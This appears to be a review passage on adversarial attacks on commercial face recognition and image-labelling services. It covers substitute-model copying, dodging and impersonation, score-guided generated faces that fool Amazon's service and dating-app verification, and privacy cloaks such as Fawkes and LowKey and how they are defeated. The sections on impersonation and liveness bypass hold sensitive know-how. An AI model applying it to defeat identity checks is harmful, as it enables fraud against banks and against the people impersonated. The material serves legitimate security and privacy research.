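| Face++, emotions | 72.1% | 70.8% | 2,000 | $1.00 |
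| Clarifai, offensive pictures | 92.1% | 91.6% | 1,500 | $1.80 |

Choosing the pictures carefully made the substitute much more accurate. For Google's flower model, a substitute trained on 2,550 ordinary pictures was 60.1% accurate, compared with 88.1% for one trained on the altered pictures.

The result is narrower than the list of companies suggests. Yu and colleagues had created the Microsoft, IBM and Google models themselves, by uploading labelled pictures to services that train a model for each customer. Only the Face++ and Clarifai models already existed. Each of the six models had a narrow task, with between two and 102 possible answers, and the researchers had suitable pictures for each task. The study does not show that a few thousand queries could reproduce a general labelling service with tens of thousands of labels.

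Similar accuracy is also a loose standard for a copy. Two models that are right on 77.9% and 76.1% of pictures could disagree on as many as 46% of them, if they never got the same picture wrong. This may not matter to someone who only wants to avoid paying for the service, but someone who wants adversarial examples needs a copy that shares the service's weaknesses, and accuracy is only indirect evidence of that.

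Suya and colleagues suspect that sharing weaknesses is the easier goal, because a surrogate can be vulnerable to the same changes as the target without agreeing with it everywhere. Early work gives this some support. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Papernot and colleagues trained substitutes on answers from services run by Google, Amazon and MetaMind, and used them to make examples that fooled those services. But the models behind those services had learned from small sets of simple pictures, such as handwritten digits, and the attacks were untargeted.

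Public weights seem to be a large part of why copying is cheap. Suya and colleagues cite a method that starts with neither pictures nor a pretrained network and needs at least four million queries to copy a model for CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories. Those queries would cost about $6,000 at Google's labelling price, compared with $7.65 for the most expensive substitute in the table. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the public network, because Yu and colleagues also had suitable pictures to send. Their tests with different starting networks are more direct evidence. AlexNet, the oldest and simplest, consistently gave the least accurate copies, and the best copy of the Face++ emotion model came from VGG-Face, the only starting network trained on faces.

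## Attacks on commercial face recognition

Some of the face models in the earlier studies, such as the one that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned, assigned each face a name from a fixed list, and those names worked like any other labels. Most commercial face recognition has to handle people who were not in its training pictures, so it compares two faces and reports how similar they are. An attacker has to change that similarity, and the difficulty depends largely on how much similarity the service requires to declare a match.

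### How a service compares two faces

*ReFace* (Hussain, Huster and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual steps in face recognition. Software finds the face in a photograph and crops the picture around it, and a network turns the crop into an embedding, which in current networks is a list of 128 to 1,024 numbers (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025, *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*). Developers train the network on labelled photographs of thousands of people, so that pictures of the same person get nearby embeddings and pictures of different people get distant ones. After training, they no longer need the layer that scored how well each name fit a photograph, and the network can produce an embedding for any face.

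Most systems scale every embedding to a length of 1. The similarity of two faces is then the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which the system calculates by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. If embeddings had only three numbers, and two photographs of one woman gave (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), their similarity would be 0.48 + 0.48 + 0, or 0.96. A photograph of someone else at (0, 0, 1) would have a similarity of 0 to both.

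The system declares a match when the cosine similarity between two embeddings is above a threshold. Kim and colleagues take 0.342, an angle of 70 degrees, as a typical value. Random embeddings would almost never reach this threshold, because two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04. A much higher threshold would reject many genuine matches, because photographs of the same person differ in age, lighting and pose.

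Commercial services usually convert the cosine to a confidence score on their own scale. Amazon's default threshold for comparing two faces is 0.8 out of 1, and Kim and colleagues report that the company recommends 0.99 for law enforcement. Both figures are confidence scores, not cosines, so they are not comparable with 0.342.

In verification, the service compares two pictures to check whether they show the same person, as when someone logs in to a bank account. In identification, or face search, it compares one picture with a gallery and returns the closest faces. A search involves more comparisons, so it has more chances for error. If a threshold lets through one pair of strangers in 1,000, a search of 500 people will produce an average of 0.5 false matches, and a search of a million people will produce an average of 1,000.

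### Dodging and impersonation

An attacker may try to dodge recognition by making the service miss a match between two pictures of the same person, such as a new photograph and one on a watch list. An attacker may also try to impersonate another person by making the service report a match with that person, perhaps to get into an account.

Let F(x) be the embedding of the attacker's picture, δ the perturbation, and t the picture that the service will compare it with. Both attacks work on the same distance:

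‖F(x + δ) − F(t)‖

The attacker maximizes this distance to dodge, with t showing the attacker, and minimizes it to impersonate, with t showing the victim. Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, compared this approach with an attack on the names that a surrogate had learned in training. With one surrogate and target, impersonation succeeded 66% of the time when they attacked the embedding and 32% when they attacked the names. Two networks trained on different people have few names in common, but their embeddings may still be arranged similarly.

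Dodging is usually easier than impersonation because the attacker only has to move an embedding out of a small region around its starting point, and moving it in almost any direction achieves this. Impersonation requires moving the embedding into a small region around the victim's, which very few directions lead to.

*Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2018) found that dodging was easier than impersonation on a commercial system, with 89% of dodging attempts succeeding and 62% of impersonation attempts. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with similar results. The organisers used a public network to alter photographs and tested them on the contestants' systems. Against the winning system, one method succeeded 41% of the time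 at dodging and 20% at impersonation, and another succeeded 14% and 6% of the time. The organisers say that impersonation was harder against every team, but their figures show the opposite for the weakest system, whose results mean little because it had an error rate of 39% even on unaltered photographs.

Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier, because the service then rejects more pairs of images, whether they show the same person or different people. A bank that wants to keep impostors out can set a high threshold and ask rejected customers to try again. An operator searching for people who don't want to be found has a reason to set it lower, but then gets more false matches.

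### Transfer from face models to commercial services

Several face networks are free to download. Two of the most widely used in this research are FaceNet, which has an open-source version, and ArcFace. ArcFace is a training method, but researchers also use the name for the networks trained with it that the InsightFace project publishes. Tremoço and colleagues made their contest pictures with one of these networks.

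Tang and colleagues trained their own surrogates and estimated the computing cost at about $10,000, which an attacker can avoid by downloading a pretrained model. In a laboratory test of impersonation, 24.6% of adversarial examples transferred when the surrogate had as much training data as the target, but only 14.5% did when it had a tenth as much and 7.1% when it had a hundredth. To reach 62% on the commercial system, they trained surrogates on 4 million photographs and added many pictures of the attacker and the victim. The standard transfer method of the time reached 11%.

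Earlier attacks mostly assumed white-box access. Zhong and Deng credit Sharif and colleagues (2016) with the first gradient-based attack on face recognition. Sharif's team confined the perturbation to the frames of a pair of glasses, printed the frames and wore them, and achieved both dodging and impersonation. The perturbation could still work after a camera had photographed it. The team had full access to the networks they attacked, so the result did not show whether the attack would work on a commercial service whose network was unknown.

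Zhong and Deng tested four commercial services without using the services' answers to guide the attack. They used Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test with 3,000 pairs of photographs that match and 3,000 that don't. They altered 4,069 of the photographs so that matching pairs would look different to a face network and other pairs would look alike. To improve transfer, they randomly switched off a small part of the surrogate in each round. They then submitted each pair to each service once.

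| Service | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on altered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.5% | 69.3% |
| Microsoft | 98.1% | 70.9% |
| Baidu | 97.7% | 72.1% |
| Face++ | 97.0% | 73.9% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Errors by Amazon's service rose from about 32 in 6,000 pairs to more than 1,800. Combining the scores of all four services gave 72.3%, slightly worse than Face++ alone, so the services must have failed largely on the same pairs. The accuracy figures mix dodging with impersonation, so they do not show how often each succeeded.

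Five open networks scored between 51% and 71% on the same altered pairs, so the commercial services were somewhat harder to fool than most of the open networks. Zhong and Deng made the pictures with their own private models. The test therefore shows that the services shared weaknesses with networks they had no known connection to, but it does not measure what an attacker could do with a downloaded public model.

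In laboratory tests, a small surrogate model can be enough to fool larger networks. Adversarial examples that Zhong and Deng made on a MobileNet, the predecessor of MobileNetV2, impersonated the chosen person on a 50-layer ResNet 92% of the time and on an Inception-ResNet 65% of the time. They had trained all three networks on the same collection of faces, which probably helped. The result doesn't show whether the ImageNet version of MobileNetV2 would work as a surrogate.

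Hussain and colleagues sped up the attack by training a separate network to produce a perturbation for any face in a single pass. This took about 3 milliseconds on a graphics card, compared with nearly 4 seconds for PGD. They trained the network using ten surrogates they had built themselves from a public collection of photographs. The perturbation budget was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 levels out of 255. They tested only dodging, on services from Amazon and Microsoft, using 500 matching and 500 non-matching pairs for verification and a gallery of 500 people for search.

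| Test | Original photographs | Altered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, accuracy on all pairs | 91.0% | 50.1% |
| Microsoft, matching pairs recognised | 83.0% | 2.1% |
| Amazon, accuracy on all pairs | 95.5% | 64.7% |
| Amazon, matching pairs recognised | 91.0% | 30.2% |
| Amazon, right person ranked first in a search | 82.0% | 16.4% |

Microsoft's service recognised almost none of the matching pairs, despite its overall accuracy of 50.1%. Half the pairs showed different people, so a service that rejected every pair would score 50%. Amazon's service recognised nearly a third of the matching pairs. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a match for both companies. At Amazon's default threshold of 0.8, its service would have recognised the same number of altered pairs or fewer, but it might also have missed more of the original ones.

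The perturbations also transferred to a public FaceNet network that was not used to build the attack. Again, the researchers had trained their own surrogates instead of downloading them. An attacker with the same photographs and enough computing power could also train surrogates, but neither study separately measures how much public weights help.

### Generating a face that matches someone else

In July 2025, Kim and colleagues reported an impersonation attack that generates a new face rather than adding noise to an existing photograph. The face is meant to look to people like someone other than the victim, perhaps of a different sex, but the service accepts it as the victim. It is an adversarial example only in a broad sense, since nothing limits how far its pixels may differ from those of any original.

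The method relies on a property of projection, which here means keeping k of an embedding's d numbers and setting the others to zero. If the original embedding has length 1, the cosine between it and the projected embedding equals the projected embedding's length. For example, keeping the first two numbers of (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) gives (2/3, 2/3, 0), so the cosine is √(4/9 + 4/9), or about 0.94. Scaling the projected embedding back to length 1 doesn't change the angle.

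Now suppose the embedding is random. The squares of its d numbers add up to 1, and no position is special, so each square is 1/d on average. The k squares that survive therefore add up to k/d on average, and

expected value of cos² θ = k/d

where θ is the angle between the embedding and its projection. The result holds for any k-dimensional subspace, meaning a flat slice through the centre of the sphere, however the slice is tilted.

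With k = 128 and d = 512, the expected squared cosine is 0.25, which gives a similarity of about 0.5. A system with a threshold of 0.342 would still report a match, although the projection has discarded three quarters of the dimensions. Kim and colleagues used k = 100 in their main tests, which gives a similarity of about 0.44 in 512 dimensions. The distribution they derive implies that about 95% of random embeddings would keep a similarity between 0.38 and 0.49.

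An attacker can therefore find it easy to pass a threshold that strangers would almost never pass by chance. Nobody picked at random would have a similarity of 0.44 to the victim, but a 100-dimensional subspace contains so many possible embeddings that one of them will nearly always be that close, whoever the victim is.

This helps an attacker only if the embeddings in the subspace correspond to faces of the desired kind. Kim and colleagues conjecture that there are subspaces in which nearly every embedding belongs to a face with some shared attribute, such as being female. To test this, they used labelled photographs to find the directions in which one group's embeddings varied most. They then mixed those directions and passed the mixtures to a generator, a network that produces a face from an embedding. The resulting faces generally kept the attribute, though some attributes worked less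 well, and faces meant to be under ten years old sometimes looked older. The researchers conclude that the conjecture is true, but a set of generated pictures can't establish that. The attack doesn't need the conjecture to hold perfectly, and its success rate is a more direct test.

### What the similarity scores add

An attacker with the service's network could compute the victim's embedding, project it and use a generator to make a face image from the result. An outsider can't compute the embedding but can locate it from similarity scores. In the three-dimensional example, if the attacker has reference faces at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the victim's similarity to each is 2/3. These two scores are the coordinates that the projection keeps.

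Kim and colleagues used 100 generated reference faces that shared the desired attribute. Comparing the victim's photograph with each gives 100 scores, which together determine how to mix the reference faces, much as distances to several landmarks determine a position on a map. The attacker mixes the embeddings that a local face network produces for the reference faces, and a generator turns the mixture into a new face.

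This works only if the same mixture of the same faces produces nearly the same person in two separately trained networks. The researchers tested this with 10,000 random mixtures, using a third network to judge whether the two resulting faces matched. The faces nearly always matched when the reference faces shared an attribute, but hardly ever when the reference pictures were random pixels.

With Kim and colleagues' method, the attacker no longer needs a perturbation to carry over from one network to another, but still needs a face network and a matching generator to draw the picture. In the Amazon tests, the researchers used a public ArcFace network for this purpose. Their claim that the method removes the need to rely on transfer and open-source surrogates is therefore only partly right.

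The attacker can choose all the comparisons in advance because none depends on an earlier answer, so an operator watching for a long series of gradually changing pictures would not see one. The figure of 100 images per victim excludes a preliminary step in which the attacker compares the reference faces with one another. This step takes up to 10,000 comparisons (100 × 100), or 4,950 if the attacker skips repeats and comparisons of a face with itself. The attacker needs to do this only once for each set of reference faces, so the average for 100 victims would be at most 200 comparisons each. At Amazon's rate of $0.0010 per picture, and if each comparison counts as one picture, the preliminary step would cost at most $10 and each victim another 10 cents.

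The table shows the results against Amazon's service for victims from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs. Each row gives the attribute that the generated face was supposed to have.

| Attribute | Transfer only, threshold 0.8 | With scores, threshold 0.8 | Transfer only, threshold 0.99 | With scores, threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 23.8% | 94.2% | 1.2% | 14.6% |
| Female | 33.2% | 92.0% | 1.6% | 8.6% |
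| White | 62.8% | 98.2% | 6.6% | 41.0% |
| Black | 22.2% | 99.2% | 1.4% | 40.8% |
| Asian | 35.6% | 98.8% | 1.8% | 24.6% |

At the default threshold, the attack usually fails without the scores and nearly always works with them. The stricter threshold stops most attempts, but 41% still succeed, which is a high rate for a setting that Amazon recommends to the police. An attacker with an account could also check each generated face with one more comparison and use only those that pass.

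In these experiments, software checked whether a generated face had the right attribute, and the tests on Amazon used Amazon's own classifier for this. That is a weaker test than asking people whether the face looks like the victim. A generated man might still resemble the woman he is supposed to match, and a guard comparing the two pictures might notice the resemblance.

Transfer did far worse on a more varied group of people, the FairFace collection. More than three quarters of the people in FairFace are not white, while LFW and a widely used public training collection are more than three quarters white. With FairFace victims, transfer alone succeeded against Amazon's service at most 0.01% of the time at the default threshold. Attacks that used scores succeeded 93.9% of the time for male faces and 91.0% for female faces.

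The same gap appeared with ordinary adversarial noise. In a test on open networks, Kim and colleagues used PGD to make perturbations that fooled the surrogate on 99.8% of pictures from both LFW and FairFace. The same perturbations fooled a second network on 87.6% of the LFW pictures but only 5.3% of the FairFace ones. The researchers suggest that separately trained networks agree less about kinds of faces that are rare in their training data. If so, transfer rates measured on celebrities, including those in the table, could greatly overstate the danger that an attacker without access to scores poses to other people.

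Success also depended on the generator. The researchers tested one they had trained themselves and Arc2Face, which anyone can download, on LFW and FairFace with male and female faces. With scores and the default threshold, attacks on Amazon succeeded 86% to 94% of the time with their own generator and 67% to 84% with Arc2Face. At a threshold of 0.99, the rates were 4.5% to 13.7% with their own and at most 3.3% with Arc2Face. An attacker who relied entirely on downloads would thus have done well at the default threshold but badly at 0.99.

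### Cropping, compression and blur

In many laboratory tests, researchers alter a picture they have already cropped and pass it straight to the face network. A real service finds and crops the face itself, usually by a method the attacker doesn't know. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much this difference affects dodging. They used three existing attacks and an ArcFace network to alter 3,000 celebrity photographs, then tested the results on the same network, changing only how the pictures were prepared.

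When the attack and the system used the same software to find the face, nearly every altered picture evaded recognition. With different software, the success rate stayed above 90% for many combinations but fell to 22% for the worst. Different programs cropped the faces differently, which changed the parts of the picture the network relied on, so noise designed for one crop was less effective in another. The method of shrinking the cropped picture made little difference.

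Noise can interfere with an attack even when the software is the same, because it slightly shifts where the software finds the face. LowKey is an attack designed to protect people's own photographs from recognition. When the software found the face again, the similarity between the original and the altered picture rose from −0.58 to −0.30, which is still far too low for a match.

An attacker can recover much of the loss by varying the crop and size while computing the perturbation. This raised LowKey's success rate from 66% to 90% against one system with different face-detection software. The attacker needs only a few public programs that crop faces in different ways, and doesn't need to know anything about the software that the service uses.

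Compression and blurring remove some of the adversarial perturbation. In Zhong and Deng's study, an undefended ArcFace network classified 54% of the altered pairs correctly. Heavy JPEG compression raised this to 74% and blurring to 78%, while accuracy on the original pairs fell by about 0.2 percentage points. But Zhong and Deng had not designed the perturbations to survive either treatment, so an attacker who anticipated them might do better.

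Blurring is also of little use against coarse changes. The most resistant system in the contest run by Tremoço and colleagues combined a FaceNet network with blurring. It missed a match only 14% of the time with one kind of fine noise, but 71% with a grid of black lines and 82% with changes to the most significant bits of the pixel values. People would easily notice either of these last two changes. The system was also much more accurate than its rivals on unaltered photographs, so blurring may not fully explain its resistance to noise.

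The results against Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Face++ already include the effects of whatever cropping and resizing those services did. This unknown preprocessing may have weakened the attacks, but it did not stop them. Because of it, a dodging rate measured on an open network with already cropped pictures is a poor guide to the rate on a commercial service.

### A face in front of a camera

All the attacks on commercial services described so far used digital files. A person walking past a camera cannot control individual pixels, and the lighting, distance and angle keep changing. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, tried dodging under these conditions with a printed grey patch worn on the forehead. They designed the patch on ArcFace by random search, adding blurred spots to a blank rectangle. At each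 step they kept whichever of 32 random spots most reduced the similarity between two photographs of the same person. Because ArcFace is public, an attacker can run the thousands of comparisons this requires on their own computer.

Ten people wore the patch while walking towards a camera, indoors and outdoors, for a minute each time. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of the video frames. FaceNet, which the researchers had not used to design the patch, misidentified them in 92% to 99%.

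FaceNet's higher rate is probably partly due to the network's sensitivity to anything on the forehead. In digital tests on LFW, the researchers pasted another person's forehead onto each face, which fooled FaceNet 68% of the time and ArcFace only 6%. The designed patch fooled them 86% and 81% of the time, respectively. The design clearly matters for ArcFace, but much of the effect on FaceNet might not require an adversarial pattern. The physical results also lack a rate for the same people without a patch.

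The share of frames in which the patch works overstates how useful it would be against surveillance. ArcFace still identified the wearer correctly in roughly a third of the frames, and a system that raises an alert after one good match would probably get one within seconds. The patch might work better at a gate that takes a single picture, but a guard there would see it, and the researchers describe it as conspicuous. They did not test impersonation or any commercial service.

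Many systems that verify identity through a camera also run a liveness check, which tests that a real person is present. This check should reject an altered photograph held up on paper or a screen, so the high success rates for digital files do not apply to a login that takes its own live picture. Those rates are more relevant to systems where people upload photographs or an operator searches existing ones. A liveness check may not stop someone wearing a patch or printed glasses, because the wearer really is present. Kaznacheev and colleagues report no test with a liveness check, so it is unknown how often a wearer would pass one.

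A liveness check also gives no protection if the false picture is the one on file, since the person in front of the camera is real. Kim and colleagues generated faces from their own selfies, registered them as profile photographs on popular dating apps, then passed the apps' live face checks in person and received verification badges.

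## The same methods used for privacy and testing

People can also dodge face recognition to protect themselves. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Clearview AI, which collected more than 3 billion photographs from the web and built a face-recognition system with them, without telling the people pictured. To stay out of such a system, someone can run a public face network on a laptop and use PGD to alter each photograph before posting it, so that its embedding moves away from those of their other photographs. If the changes are small, friends still recognise the face. *Fawkes* calls such a change a cloak.

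Public weights matter more to someone hiding from a face-recognition service than to many attackers. A fraudster can send a hosted service as many trial pictures as he can pay for, but someone hiding from it might first have to show it the face they want to hide. *Face-Off* (Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues, 2020) gives this as one reason for relying on transfer instead of queries.

### Photographs to search with and photographs to learn from

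A service may try to identify the person in an altered photograph, as when a social network receives a new picture and tries to name the person in it. Or it may learn from the altered photograph and later try to identify the person in a clean one, perhaps from a street camera. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (2021) similarly distinguishes altering the data that a system makes predictions about from altering the data that trains it. Many face services store each person's photographs as references instead of retraining on them. For the person posting the photographs, storing references is much like training, because they must alter the photographs before the service makes its comparison.

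Suppose each embedding had two numbers, with Alice's real face at (1, 0) and her cloaked photographs at (0, 1). A service stores the cloaked photographs under her name. A street camera takes an uncloaked picture of her at (0.96, 0.28). Its similarity to her stored photographs is 0.28, below the typical threshold of 0.342, so the service does not identify her. If the service also stores a stranger's photograph at (0.8, −0.6), the street picture's similarity to it is 0.60, and the service reports the stranger. But if the service had also stored one uncloaked photograph of Alice at (1, 0), the similarity would be 0.96, and it would identify her.

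Face-Off alters photographs that a face-recognition service will use as search queries. It finds the face, computes a perturbation on a surrogate network and multiplies the result by an adjustable factor to help it transfer. In August 2018, Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared altered pictures of the actor Matt Damon with the originals on Microsoft's Azure Face, Amazon Rekognition and Face++. As the factor rose, the match confidence fell below 0.5 on all three. Face++ required a perturbation about twice as large as Azure did. The same files still worked when the researchers resubmitted them in August 2020, though better on some services than on others.

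Those results come from one pair of faces, since every perturbation pushed Damon towards Leonardo DiCaprio. A broader test used 30 pairings of six celebrities and checked whether the right person was still among the top three matches. With the perturbation multiplied by 1.8, the right person was in the top three 96% of the time on Face++, 95% on Amazon and 78% on Azure. Multiplying it by 5 lowered these figures to 54%, 55% and 16%.

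People may not want to post pictures altered that much. In a survey using factors from 1.4 to 2.4, 40% of respondents were willing to post at least one altered portrait. Most were willing to post pictures in which the face was a small part of the scene, except at the highest factors. The survey and the broader test used different surrogates, so the factors are not strictly comparable, but the survey pictures seem to have been altered too little to hide anyone reliably. For some people, including members of minorities, even strong perturbations failed to transfer. This fits the poor transfer that Kim and colleagues later measured on more varied faces.

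Fawkes alters photographs before a service trains on them. It picks another person whose face the network places far from the user's, then searches for a small change that moves the user's embedding towards that person's. A model trained on the cloaked photographs therefore associates the user with the wrong part of the embedding space. To test commercial services, Shan and colleagues uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of one member of their team, then submitted 32 clean ones. The ordinary cloak prevented recognition every time on Microsoft's service, 34% of the time on Amazon's and never on Face++. A cloak computed on an adversarially trained network prevented recognition every time on all three.

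One person's photographs are weak evidence, and Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) got a very different result in *LowKey*. They used more than 100,000 photographs of 530 celebrities, cloaked the reference photographs of 100 of the celebrities, and searched with clean photographs. For Amazon's service, they added a million pictures of other people to the references. They compared Fawkes at its strongest setting with their own tool, LowKey.

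| Reference photographs | Amazon, right person ranked first | Amazon, right person in top 50 | Microsoft, right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Cloaked with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Cloaked with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

LowKey pushes the embedding away from the original in four networks at once, with and without blurring. Its calculation also includes the step where a service finds and straightens the face. Cherepanova and colleagues trained the networks themselves, on more than five million photographs, so the table does not show what someone using downloaded networks could achieve. But they then put LowKey on a website, where people could use it without a network of their own or any technical skill.

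### A published photograph cannot change

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that tools like Fawkes and LowKey cannot protect people for long. Once a company has copied a cloaked photograph, the owner cannot alter the copy. The company can choose its network later, and a photograph of someone aged 20 can still identify them at 30. The cloak therefore fails if the company finds even one network over those years that resists it.

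The company can wait for such a network. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, worked only against the network it was designed to fool. An update in April 2021 also fooled several older networks, but not MagFace, which had appeared a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace, but not a CLIP model that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had fine-tuned on faces. Updating the tool did not protect photographs already online. When half of a user's photographs carried the old Fawkes cloak and half the new one, the network that the update was designed to fool made errors only 6% of the time.

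A company that doesn't want to wait can train against the cloak. Both tools were public, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran them on photographs of half the celebrities in their collection and trained a network to recognise each person from both cloaked and clean photographs. Before this training, the network had an error rate of 55% to 77% for people who had used a cloak, compared with 8% for everyone else. Afterwards, cloaked users were no harder to recognise than other people. Training against a cloak is much easier than ordinary adversarial training, because the cloak cannot adapt to the new network.

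The researchers also trained a detector that found 99.8% of cloaked photographs, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged were cloaked. A company could discard the flagged photographs and keep any clean ones. The experiments used tidy, already cropped celebrity photographs and cloaked one person at a time, which the researchers admit may have made the company's task easier. The argument about timing does not depend on these conditions.

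The objection is weaker when the service searches with the altered photograph. The service then has to choose its face-recognition network before the user alters the photograph, so the user can adapt the cloak to that network, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues themselves say. But this advantage lasts only if the service doesn't keep the photograph. A social media platform that stores an upload can search with it again after changing its face-recognition network.

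Supporters of cloaking could also reply that temporary protection is worth having, and that a company may not bother to defeat a tool that few people use. But defeating it takes little extra computation. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used a more resistant network only when the main one found no confident match, so fewer than 2% of clean photographs went through both. They also worry that cloaks give people false confidence, leading some to post photographs they would otherwise have kept private.

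Uncloaked photographs also weaken protection. Shan and colleagues proposed adding pictures under a decoy identity, which kept protection above 80% even when half of a user's photographs were uncloaked. But a company can use only photographs posted before cloaking tools appeared, which most people cannot now withdraw. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws restricting face recognition rather than better cloaks.

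### Do cloaks work on current systems?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, tested Fawkes and two other tools, OPOM and AMT-GAN, on Amazon's service and Face++. Most of the altered photographs still matched the originals. The researchers say the tools used to work and the companies have since fixed the weaknesses. Their test does not show this, because they did not compare the same files on older and newer versions of the services, and Cherepanova and colleagues had already found in 2021 that Fawkes was weak against Amazon's service. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also used Fawkes at its middle setting and did not test LowKey.

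One proposal is to replace the face with a similar-looking one that has a different identity. Friends would still recognise the person from hair, clothes and context, while a better network would only identify the new face more accurately. This answers much of the objection about future networks, but the user has to accept a picture that no longer quite shows their own face.

*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, November 2026) gives another reason to doubt published success rates. Researchers often shrink the whole photograph to fit the network, instead of straightening and cropping the face as real services do. The team put the same 1,000 cloaked photographs through both processes. One cloak came from MI-FGSM, a standard attack with momentum, and the other from the team's own earlier method, which concentrates the changes on the face. The table shows how often each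 cloak prevented a match, averaged over four networks that each served in turn as the hidden target.

| Cloak | Whole photograph | Face straightened and cropped | Face straightened and cropped, with a cloak designed for this |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 54.8% | 24.4% | 74.6% |
| Changes concentrated on the face | 92.9% | 86.0% | 98.2% |

On three newer networks not used to design the cloaks, realistic preparation removed 90% to 98% of MI-FGSM's protection and 20% to 69% of the other method's.

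Most of the damage came from resizing, and losing the background hardly mattered. The laboratory process shrinks a photograph 256 pixels wide to 112, while the realistic one shrinks a region about 199 pixels wide to 112. The face is therefore 1.28 times larger in the realistic process when it reaches the network, and the noise no longer lines up with the points that the network samples. Moving those points by half a pixel in the shrunken picture lowered MI-FGSM's success rate by up to 55.5 percentage points.

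Parlayıcı and colleagues largely solved the problem by including the straightening step in the calculation, as LowKey had done in 2021. This raised protection by 24 to 58 percentage points on a commercial service and the three newer networks. Cloaks can therefore still work on current systems if their designers account for how those systems prepare photographs. But none of the systems tested had trained against the cloaks, so the results do not address the objection raised by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues.

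*Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) combined cloaking with photo editing. The tool uses a public image generator to make a requested change, such as adding glasses or lipstick, while also pushing the face towards that of another chosen person. In tests on four face networks, each hidden from the tool in turn, the altered face passed as the chosen person 86.5% of the time on one photo collection and 75.6% on another.

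Those rates may be too high. Parlayıcı and colleagues show that they rely on four match thresholds that researchers have copied from one another since 2021. At these thresholds, 1% of pairs of strangers should count as matches, but 2.3% to 5.4% do when the network receives whole photographs. In Flux-Guard's first collection, even the unaltered photographs matched the chosen person 10.4% of the time on average. Chance resemblance could account for part of that, since there were only four chosen people.

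For the commercial services Face++ and Aliyun, Wang and colleagues (2026) report only the services' average confidence that the altered face showed the chosen person, which was higher than for rival tools. They don't report a success rate for either service or whether the services still matched the altered photograph to its owner, which is what matters for privacy. A face can resemble two people, and Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that the owner may then appear second on the list of matches. They add that impersonating a real person could implicate that person in something they did not do.

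Public models also help people undo cloaks. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) describes how pretrained image generators can remove adversarial noise from a picture. In Flux-Guard's tests, its pictures withstood such cleaning better than those of rival tools. Fawkes may leave more of the face intact than its users expect. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) rebuilt faces from the embeddings of photographs cloaked with Fawkes, and the rebuilt faces still had a high success rate against a small network of the kind that runs on phones.

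### Testing face recognition from outside

Testers run the same attacks to find out how easily a system fails. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) built *RobFR*, a public benchmark of 15 ordinary face networks, nine defended ones and two commercial services, from Microsoft and Tencent. For the networks whose weights they had, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer for each pair of faces. On a version of MobileNetV2 trained for faces, the median perturbation was 1.17 levels out of 255 for dodging and 0.91 for impersonation.

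Impersonation required a smaller change than dodging on 14 of the 15 ordinary networks, although it is usually harder against commercial services. Low thresholds may partly explain this result. MobileNetV2's threshold corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.23, well below the typical 0.342.

More accurate networks were not consistently harder to fool, and small ones such as MobileNet were generally easier. Adversarial training raised the median perturbation needed to fool a network to about 10 levels, but accuracy on unaltered faces fell from about 99% to between 85% and 91%. A developer needs measurements like these to decide whether to accept that loss. Outsiders can take them only on networks whose weights they can get, so Yang and colleagues had to test the commercial services with examples made on other networks.

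Audits of accuracy and bias require much less access. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru submitted photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries to services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify faces as male or female. The services misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. All three companies then released new versions. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's service, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women. This suggests that the three companies improved in response to the audit and not only through general progress.

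| What the tester wants to know | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| The smallest change that fools a network | The network's weights |
| Whether examples made on a public network transfer to a service | The public network's weights and an account with the service |
| How often strangers would match at different thresholds | Similarity scores and labelled photographs |
| Whether a service makes more errors for some groups | An account and labelled photographs |

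The last test needs no public weights, so its benefits are a reason to keep hosted services open to outside customers rather than to publish networks. Scores are not always detailed enough for the third test. Parlayıcı and colleagues could not set a single threshold with a 1% false-match rate for one of the two commercial services they tried.

### The protester and the fraudster

A rule that allowed people to alter portraits for privacy but forbade it for fraud would need a detectable difference between the two uses. A protester and a man wanted for fraud could each alter a portrait in the same way, with the same public face network. Hers might keep a face search engine from matching the portrait she posts online to a photograph from a demonstration, while his might keep a bank from matching the portrait he uploads to open an account to its pictures of known fraudsters.

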